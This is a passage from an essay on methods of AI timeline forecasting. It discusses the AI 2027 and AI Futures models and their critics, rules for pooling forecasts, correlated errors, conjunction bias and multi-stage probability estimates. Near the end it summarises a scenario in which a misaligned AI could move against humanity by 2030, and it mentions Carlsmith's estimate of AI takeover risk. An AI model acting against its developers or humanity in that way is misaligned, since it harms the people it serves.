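On this curve, the choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast date. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches six weeks of working time after 26 months and ten years after 33. The 80-fold difference between their thresholds moves the date by seven months, compared with 25 months if the doubling time were constant.

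The starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. If AI today could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would still reach a ten-year horizon in just under 40 months. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the published simulation, and the most likely date was still 2026. The median was later, at 2035, because the simulation also included curves that do not reach infinity.

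The inputs that matter are the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten. Dividing the first by the second gives the time until the forecast reaches infinity. If each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last, instead of 10 percent, that time would rise from 40 months to 80. At 15 percent, it would fall to 27 months. The original model assigned no uncertainty to the 10 percent figure.

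A computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out most of this in a critique in June 2025. Titotal thought the formula had little support from theory or data, though a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. But METR defines the horizon by how often a model succeeds, and even a model better than any person might succeed less often as tasks got longer. The argument also doesn't show when the acceleration should begin. Late in the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and titotal saw nothing that would cause such a jump, since the model counted AI's help with research separately.

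To test how much the data could narrow the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's time horizon measurements. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The 11 data points could not determine which curve to use, so the choice depended on the forecaster's judgment.

Other objections concerned how the model worked and how its builders presented it. When titotal ran the model backwards, it showed AI progress about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The forecasters described their second method as fitting a curve to a research benchmark, but the simulation used their own estimates of when AI would reach the target score. A widely shared graph of the forecast also had not come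 from the model.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended adjusting estimates by judgement and including factors that had no data, arguing that leaving a factor out is also a guess about its effect. He called the model the "least bad" one available. He first said the critique would not move his median significantly, but later added that it might.

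Being "least bad" is a reason to consult this model before others, but the best of several poor models may still deserve little weight. Titotal recommended plans that would work under a wide range of AI timelines, and Lifland largely agreed. He added, fairly, that choosing such plans still requires some idea of how likely the different timelines are.

### The AI Futures Model

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a replacement in December. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a three-stage simulation in which AI takes over more and more of the research that improves it.

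The model first estimates when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, would arrive. It extends METR's trend to the horizon such an AI would need, then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward. It also allows doublings to get easier as horizons lengthen.

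An Automated Coder can write experiments quickly, but somebody must still decide which ones are worth running. The builders call this skill research taste, and the second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher at it. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research.

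In the last stage, AI does all the research, and progress may speed itself up. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last under the median settings, but less time than the last in 38 percent of simulations. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years when each is 20 percent longer than the last, and 19 months when each is 30 percent shorter, which is roughly what the AI 2027 model assumed. The full model divides less sharply into fast and slow cases because computing power also keeps growing.

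With Lifland's median settings, the old model's simpler method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 with a superexponential trend, or September 2028 with an exponential one. The new model puts it in December 2031, between three and five years later. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
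| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on progress | 1 year |

The largest change corrected the old model's mistaken implicit assumption that if AI permanently doubled the research effort, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected, and the builders say that changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence did. Someone who saw only the two medians might have concluded that AI progress had stalled in 2025.

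If correcting a model's structure can move its median by several years while the evidence barely changes, the range of dates from any one version, including the new one, is probably too narrow. Under Kokotajlo's own settings, replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one also delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, though an exponential trend with the faster doubling time seen since 2024 brings it back to 2030.

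### Open assumptions and false authority

AI Futures Project argues that a model is worth building even when many of its inputs are guesses, because other people can then see and change those guesses. The two models above are good evidence for this. Crox could replace Cotra's growth rates and get a new date, and titotal could find the assumption that produced infinity. If Cotra had only said "about 2050, in my judgement", critics could have disagreed, but they could not have traced the error to algorithmic progress.

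One reader of Cotra's draft argued in a comment that people should put their disagreements into her model instead of averaging its answer with those of other methods. For example, someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can raise the computation requirement and slow the rate at which it falls. This works well for disagreements about inputs, but less well for someone who thinks computation is the wrong thing to measure, since they would still have to express their view in terms of computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised an objection of this kind because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. So far this has not happened, and Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with the right structure and a wrong input.

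The opposing criticism is that equations make guesses look like findings. A commenter on titotal's critique argued that if forecasters choose both the curve and the parameters it is sensitive to by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that the many free parameters were a reason to distrust the model, and that how much depended on them was not stated prominently in the write-up. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared readers would dismiss a model he considered informative.

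The models did change the forecasters' minds, though, which drawing by hand would not have done. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he moved towards the model's later date because he trusted the model more than his intuition. Building a model can also show a forecaster that her beliefs are inconsistent. If she thinks a threshold is 13 doublings away and expects a doubling every four months with no acceleration, she cannot also expect AI to reach it within two years.

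Outsiders benefit from a published model only if somebody checks it. The *AI 2027* website drew almost a million visitors within weeks, and few of them can have read the code, so the graph would have seemed authoritative to most readers well before the criticism appeared. The charge of false authority applies most strongly to how forecasters present a model, and they can answer much of it by printing the results of a sensitivity analysis beside the headline date. Readers would have learned more from a graph showing that changing one assumption from 10 percent to 5 percent doubles the time to infinity than from a smooth curve based on thousands of simulations.

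In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky makes a more modest case for Cotra's method. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Limits require less precise inputs than a median does, but they can be wrong for the same reasons. Anyone who ruled out transformative AI before 2030 because the model gave it an 8 percent chance would have been relying on the mistaken growth rate.

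### Adjustments outside the model

Few forecasters adopt their model's answer unchanged. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data. He moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range on both sides.

Such adjustments are reasonable because a forecaster usually knows things that her model leaves out. But if she changes every unwelcome result back to her original estimate, she loses the benefit of having a model.

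A forecaster who doubts a model's assumptions can show how she adjusts its output as a calculation. Suppose the model gives a 50 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2030. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would put the chance at 20 percent. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 41 percent. Critics can then dispute the 30 percent or the 20 percent, instead of a vague appeal to caution.

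A forecaster who adjusts a model's result should check that the model does not already include her reason for the change. Someone who uses the AI Futures Model and then moves the date earlier because AI is speeding up research counts that effect twice. She should also look for reasons to adjust in both directions. Lifland thought that unknown mistakes in the model probably made progress after the Automated Coder look too fast, but he raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

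Pressure from other people is harder to correct for. Cotra noticed that she had a motive to change her forecast too little, because a large revision might make her earlier work look unreasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She did not know how to weigh these influences, but by naming them she at least let readers see which way she might be leaning.

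Kokotajlo disclosed that private information, which readers cannot check, pushed him towards earlier dates. He did say publicly what would change his mind. AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would count towards shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less towards longer ones. Stating these thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Finally, a forecaster can publish both the model's date and her own, so that others can later check whether her judgement improved on the model. Lifland did this with the AI 2027 model, forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030 when the model's output was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth, but his evidence so far is mostly a newer model that he helped build, which could also be wrong.

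## Combining forecasts that share evidence

Lifland published two forecast dates for the same event, his model's and his own. A reader who also looks at Metaculus, an expert survey and a rival model may have five forecasts, and will usually want a single probability to plan with. Pooling is forecasters' term for combining several probabilities into one by a stated rule. The best rule depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share.

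### Three pooling rules

In an invented example, three forecasters give AGI a 5, 20 and 60 percent chance of arriving by a certain date. The simplest way to combine these forecasts is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by three. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root. Some forecasters then extremize the result by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability further from one half.

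| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 20 + 60)/3 | 28% |
| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of (1/19 × 1/4 × 3/2) = 0.27, then 0.27/1.27 | 21% |
| The same, extremized with an exponent of 1.5 | 0.27¹·⁵ = 0.14, then 0.14/1.14 | 12% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the forecasters is right and the reader has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all of them are competent and each has read the evidence a little differently. It also gives the same result whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as they agree on its likelihood ratio. If all three agree that a new result has a likelihood ratio of 3, for example, the pooled probability becomes 45 percent in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it becomes 46 percent if they update first and 54 percent if they pool first.

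Extreme forecasts have much more influence on the geometric mean than on the arithmetic mean. If the lowest forecast drops from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean falls only from 28 to 27 percent, but the geometric mean falls from 21 to 7. This helps if the forecaster has learned something decisive, but hurts if she is overconfident. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

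*Average probabilities, not log odds* points out another drawback of the geometric mean of odds. Suppose three experts consider three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, such as AGI arriving before 2035, from 2035 to 2050, or later or never. Each expert gives 50 percent to a different possibility and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each possibility about 32.5 percent, so the three add up to about 97 percent. The arithmetic mean gives each one third. A forecaster can scale the geometric results up to 100 percent, but then her answer depends on how she divided the future into possibilities.

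### How the rules have performed

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their rule, an extremized geometric mean of odds, beat several widely used alternatives. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the exponents that worked best ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. For the three forecasts above, an exponent of 1.2 gives 18 percent and an exponent of 3.9 gives 0.6 percent, so a forecaster who extremizes without data to fit the exponent is mostly guessing.

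Results from about 850 resolved Metaculus questions are less favourable to extremizing. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 lowered the geometric mean's score only to 0.115, and it did worse on a second measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. All these methods gave recent forecasts more weight. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so favouring recent forecasts helped more than changing how they were combined.

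The geometric mean of odds is therefore a reasonable default for pooling people's judgements, but its advantage is small. None of these tests can show which exponent suits forecasts of AGI, because no such forecasts have resolved.

### When extremizing is justified

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) explains why extremizing sometimes works. Suppose a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should give a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed, since heads is twice as likely with that coin. A second forecaster also says 2/3. If she watched the same flip, the pooled answer should stay at 2/3. If she watched a different flip of the same coin, they have seen two heads between them, and the pooled answer should rise to 4/5.

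When the forecasts share evidence, the combined odds are 2 to 1, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. When their evidence is separate, the combined odds are 4 to 1, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell which exponent to use.

The exponent works in this example because the prior was one half. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that a pooled forecast should move away from the prior rather than from one half. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 percent of days, a 40 percent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 percent one because it is further from 10 percent.

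Suppose two forecasters both start from Davidson's 4.6 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and each finds evidence that raises their estimate to 20 percent. That evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. If they found the same evidence, their combined estimate is still 20 percent. If they found different evidence, the pooled odds are 1/4 × 5.2, or 1.3, which is a probability of 56 percent. In that case, extremizing away from one half with an exponent of 2 would give 6 percent, close to where they started, even though both found evidence that raised their estimates.

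Lichtendahl and colleagues add that experts often have similar training or use similar models. This shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can even justify moving the average back towards the prior.

### How many independent forecasts a group is worth

The same problem limits what a large group can add. Let each forecast have an error with variance v, and let r be the average correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

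v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v/n. The n correlated forecasts therefore reduce the variance as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones would, a formula that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish.

| Average correlation | Ten forecasts are worth | A thousand forecasts are worth |
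|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the errors in a group of forecasts have correlation r, the group's average is never more accurate than the average of 1/r independent forecasts, however large the group. If each forecaster's date for AGI is typically wrong by ten years and the correlation is 0.6, the average of ten dates is typically wrong by 8 years and the average of a thousand by 7.7. Adding one forecast with an independent error to the first ten would help more than adding the other 990, because it would make the group equivalent to 2.6 independent forecasts instead of 1.6. To get the full benefit, the reader would have to give the new forecast over a third of the weight, whereas a simple average would give it one eleventh.

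Forecasters whose errors are correlated may each be accurate, for example if they all rely on an excellent source. The formula shows only that adding more forecasters who rely on that source brings little further improvement.

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that judgements in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters did not scatter symmetrically around the true value. This was true even though economists, unlike AGI forecasters, can regularly check their predictions.

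### Shared sources in AI forecasting

Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, but there are good reasons to think it is high. The AI Futures Model extends METR's time-horizon trend. Genewein and colleagues cite METR's time-horizon paper as part of their evidence that AI can do more and more cognitive tasks, and they use Epoch AI's data for the growth of computing power. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real work, both would lose support. A reader who treats them as two separate reasons to expect rapid progress is partly counting METR's results twice.

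AI forecasters also read one another's work. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites research in which people who could see others' predictions made more correlated predictions, which could make the group less accurate. Cotra thought her friends' views might have influenced her revised dates, so her agreement with them was weaker evidence than a stranger's agreement would have been.

Forecasts from AI systems have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error* reports that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is higher among more capable models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a related risk, that many people will privately consult the same AI system before making their own forecasts and could then make the same mistake, even if they never see each other's answers.

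News coverage makes double counting especially easy. The Indian Express, Infobae, ETV Bharat and Mother Jones all covered METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models faster. If ten such reports were all based on one finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader with a 30 percent prior should move to 56 percent, the same as after reading the original. If she treated the reports as independent, she would multiply her odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise her probability above 99.99 percent. Later reports can confirm that METR published the finding, but they add almost no evidence that it is correct.

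Readers can usually find the original source of a newspaper article, but the sources behind a crowd forecast are harder to trace. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that such forecasts rarely come with the facts, reasons and models behind them. In one exercise on AI risk, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question, which leaves little time for original research. A reader who sees only the published probability cannot tell whether fifty careful forecasters relied on fifty different arguments or on the same two charts.

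### Pooling whole timelines

Timeline models raise a further problem because each one produces a distribution over dates. It is tempting to average the medians. Take a fast model and a slow model that a forecaster trusts equally:

| Milestone has arrived by | Fast model | Slow model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 2035 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 2040 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2075 | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |

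The two models' medians are 2035 and 2075, which average to 2055, but averaging their probabilities for each year gives a median of 2040. The date 2055 is also a poor summary because the fast model gives almost no chance of the milestone arriving around then. It leaves out the averaged forecast's 11 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and 25 percent chance of no arrival by 2075, which may matter more for planning than the middle of the distribution.

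In 2023 Epoch AI pooled whole distributions in a review of timeline forecasts for transformative AI or AGI. Eight of its staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right. The table shows the average weights.

| Model | Basis | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
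| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Years and inputs without success | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Past shifts to faster economic growth | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | Pace of past discoveries in AI | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a brain | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Pooled | | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

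Epoch AI used a weighted arithmetic mean here because each model starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the overall probability is found by multiplying each set's chance of being right by the probability that follows from it, then adding the results. (Epoch AI first fitted smooth curves to the models' outputs, so its pooled figures differ slightly from a weighted average of the rows.) Because the weights add up to 1, this method gives no probability to all five models being wrong. A forecaster who thinks that is likely should add a sixth row with her own guess.

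The staff's weights for Cotra's model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. The weights of the person who trusted it most give about a 41 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, and those of the person who trusted it least give 16 percent. At least for 2050, the pooling rule seems to matter less than the weights, although Epoch AI warned that it mattered more. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the figures in the table lowers the result only from 29 to 24 percent. The rule may make more difference in the far tail, where the models' dates are centuries apart.

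Epoch AI separately pooled five forecasts based on judgement: a survey of AI researchers, Metaculus, the Samotsvety group, Cotra's own forecast and Karnofsky's. It used the weighted geometric mean of odds, reasoning that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence available to them. This gave a 57 percent chance by 2050 and a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the models' median.

These five forecasts were not fully independent. Samotsvety selected its members partly for their performance on Metaculus, and Samotsvety and Metaculus together had 63 percent of the weight. Cotra had derived her forecast from her own model, and Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models in the table. Epoch AI was therefore right not to merge the two medians, because that would have counted Cotra's model again through the people who had read it. The forecasters were also predicting different events.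 Samotsvety's question, for example, was about AI that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person.

### One long argument or many weak ones

A forecaster working alone also has to combine considerations. Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single argument ("A, and B, and C, therefore X"), makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the question from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, giving limited influence to any perspective that seems unreliable.

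In sequence thinking, an error in a single step can make the conclusion badly wrong. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics (preserving one's body after death in the hope of revival), which has ten steps that Hanson considers 50 to 80 percent likely each. If the true probability of one step were 1 in 100,000, his probability for the conclusion would be too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Leaving out a necessary step would also make it too high. Sequence thinking can also give too low a probability when there is another route to the conclusion, as there could be to AGI in the benchmark argument.

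Karnofsky's remedy of limiting the influence of unreliable perspectives works differently under the two main pooling rules. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent of the weight to a speculative model that puts the probability at one in a million, while her other perspectives all put it at 50 percent. The arithmetic mean falls only to 47.5 percent, and no answer from the speculative model could move it by more than 2.5 points. The geometric mean of odds falls to 33 percent. The arithmetic mean is therefore safer for pooling models that might be completely wrong.

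A weakness of cluster thinking is that other people can hardly check it. Karnofsky says he finds it very difficult to explain which perspectives he is using and how he weighs them. This makes double counting easy to miss. Eight weak considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 10 percent prior to 74 percent if they were independent. If they were two considerations expressed in eight ways, the posterior would be 20 percent. Cluster thinking also tends to give weight to conventional opinion, which in 2020 would have pulled a forecaster towards dates that most forecasters have since abandoned.

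Karnofsky recommends sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for final decisions. He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not necessarily to more accurate beliefs, so his case applies only partly to forecasting. But he also argues that successful prediction systems usually combine several models. Some evidence suggests that one person can benefit from doing this alone. According to *Shared Item-Level Error*, averaging a person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but the benefit is larger if she reconsiders the question from a different premise. Someone forecasting AI could make one estimate from METR's trend and another from the history of research projects, and write down both before combining them.

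### Whether agreement between methods strengthens the case

Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and that this agreement is a stronger signal than any one method would provide. They describe the methods as independent but acknowledge that all have significant limitations. A sceptic would reply that the methods share evidence, because everyone has been watching the same few companies release the same few models.

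How much several forecasts should change an estimate depends heavily on whether they share evidence. Suppose any one forecasting method is twice as likely to shift towards earlier dates if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it will not. A forecaster who starts with a 30 percent probability of arrival by 2035 should raise it to 77 percent after three independent shifts, but only to 46 percent if the second and third shifts just repeat the first.

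Some evidence suggests that the methods are independent. Most of the researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey do not build timeline models. The forecasts also changed at different times. Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus median of 2039 in October 2022, so most of the fall since 2020 seems to have happened by then, while the researchers' 13-year shift came between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds. The researchers may have been persuaded by different evidence, or they may have been slower to react to the same evidence. The methods still produce different dates, which would be surprising if the forecasters were simply copying each other.

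But the sceptic better explains why the methods moved in the same direction. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and model builders all saw language models improve, and none of the three methods can separately observe how far away AGI is. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that the field draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. If the average correlation is 0.6, the three methods provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and if it is 0.3, about as much as 1.9. Either way, their agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates, but by much less than three separate confirmations would.

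Sarma and colleagues recommend including econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They may know less about AI and make worse forecasts individually. But when ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, adding an eleventh of the same kind raises the number of independent forecasts the group is equivalent to by less than 0.01. Adding a historian whose errors were independent of the others' would raise it by 0.04, even if her errors were typically five times as large, as long as her forecast got a suitably small weight.

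## Scenarios and the appearance of inevitability

Many people first encounter AI forecasting through a scenario, a detailed story about one way the future could go, often with dates and named decisions. A scenario can help people think about events that a bare probability leaves vague. But both its readers and its writers may come to see it as a deterministic narrative, a story that presents one course of events as bound to happen.

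Scenarios can appear inevitable because each step seems to follow naturally from the one before. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and with 20 steps it would be about 1 percent. But a reader who finds every step convincing may feel that the ending is about 80 percent likely.

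### Why added detail convinces people

Two events together can't be more probable than either one, because whenever both happen, each happens. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how often people break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, even though it can't be the more probable one.

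Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To check this, the researchers asked another group to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The error was less common among students who chose which statement to bet on (56 percent) and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used the rating scale (36 percent). Doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms made the same error 91 percent of the time on average, even though they knew the subject.

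In July 1982 the researchers also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters gave the more detailed event over three times the probability of the broader event that included it.

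Each forecaster in this experiment saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. People who read a published scenario also usually see the story without the outcome alone beside it for comparison.

Causal links seem to make a scenario especially persuasive. In another question, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the researchers instead made the age that of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 percent. AI scenarios consist largely of causal links, such as better coding agents leading to faster research.

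Tversky and Kahneman also observe that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to rate an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps above an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A delay to AGI is an outcome of the second kind, and it is much harder to turn into a gripping story than AGI arriving on schedule. A shortage of chips, a war, a new law or a failed research method could each cause a delay, and even if each is unlikely, there could be a good chance that at least one of them happens.

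Considering more possibilities does not always correct the error. Econlib (2006) describes an exercise in which Philip Tetlock had experts imagine, in increasing detail, how Canada might break up, for example with Quebec seceding and Alberta then drifting towards the United States. The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The effect was strongest among specialists who were "foxes", Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, were protected from the effect because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

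Canada's survival is weak evidence that the higher probabilities were wrong, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. But imagining scenarios could still mislead a forecaster. An expert might give a break-up a 10 percent chance, then think of four separate ways it could happen, give each 5 percent, and end up at 20 percent. She may have remembered possibilities she had neglected, which is a good reason to change her estimate, or she may just have found each one easier to believe after picturing it.

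### When multiplication gives too low a probability

A forecaster who knows about these errors may overcorrect by splitting an event into many stages, multiplying their probabilities and concluding that the event will almost certainly not happen. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and people find it hard to raise their estimates enough to account for that success.

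Take the ten steps at 80 percent again, but suppose the true figure depends on how hard AI progress is. There is an even chance that progress is easy, in which case each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each succeeds 65 percent of the time. Each step on its own still has an 80 percent chance. But the chance that all ten succeed is

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ = 31 percent

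This is nearly three times the earlier answer. If the first nine steps succeed, progress is almost certainly easy, so the tenth should have a 94 percent chance of success. A forecaster who leaves it at 80 percent has not accounted for the evidence from the first nine.

Different people's estimates suggest that forecasters often see stages as sharing causes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of several stages, and reviewers of his report gave their own figures. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave one stage a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too.

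The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is an entry to a 2023 essay contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work, physical work included, as cheaply as people can. They listed ten conditions for it to exist by 2043:

| Condition | Probability, given the others above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers find good enough algorithms | 60% |
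| AI can learn tasks more quickly than people do | 40% |
| An hour of human-equivalent AI work costs under $25 | 16% |
| Capable robots become cheap and common | 60% |
| Output of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI does not itself bring about a delay | 90% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not prevent it | 95% |
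| All ten | 0.4% |

A critic in the essay's online discussion compared this to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average, and answering 1/32 because each of the five must be above its own average. The right answer is one half, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The critic later withdrew part of this objection, because the $25 condition already allowed for algorithms better than the brain's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had never multiplied unconditional probabilities, and that some of their figures would have been far lower if they had not assumed success at the earlier stages.

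The two forecasters may still not have adjusted enough. Another commenter pointed out that a war over Taiwan would matter less in a world that had already expanded chip production massively. One of the forecasters agreed that their 70 percent figure might reflect today's concentration of chip factories too closely. Raising it to 90 percent changes the total only from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. But if the first five conditions had probabilities of 80, 70, 40, 80 and 70 percent, the total would be 4.7 percent, so moderate errors in the same direction can change the answer more than tenfold.

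The list also contains shocks that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up. The same commenter suggested adding an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that attracts investment. If each of these three has a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on course for transformative AGI by 2043, the total rises to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it rises to about 3 percent. One of the forecasters called it "very reasonable" to include such events.

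The 14 percent is no more trustworthy than the 0.4 percent. A world that is off course may be decades behind, as the commenter acknowledged, and a race would not by itself produce cheap robots. The definition is also demanding, so many of the conditions really are necessary. But the replies do show that this method cannot support a claim as confident as "less than 1 percent", since leaving out a few unlikely ways to succeed can change the estimate more than all the listed wars, pandemics and depressions combined.

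Both errors are easier to avoid if the forecaster separates the probability of a story from the probability of its outcome. Each added detail lowers a story's probability, because that probability is a product. Other stories can lead to the same outcome, so the outcome's probability is a sum over all the stories that lead to it, including those nobody has written.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most widely discussed AI scenario. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarises the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and AI passes human level around the middle of the year. By early 2028 it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at everything. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries cut corners on safety as they race.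 If the AI turns out to be misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), it could move against humanity as early as 2030. Readers can choose an ending in which the race continues or one in which the leading company slows down.

According to Alexander, the team hoped a concrete scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. The second hope was reasonable, because it is hard to critique the claim that AI may soon change everything, but a critic can ask how a particular system could exist by January 2027. titotal's critique of the underlying model was very specific. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also anticipated much of what followed, which suggests that scenarios can be informative when skilled forecasters write them.

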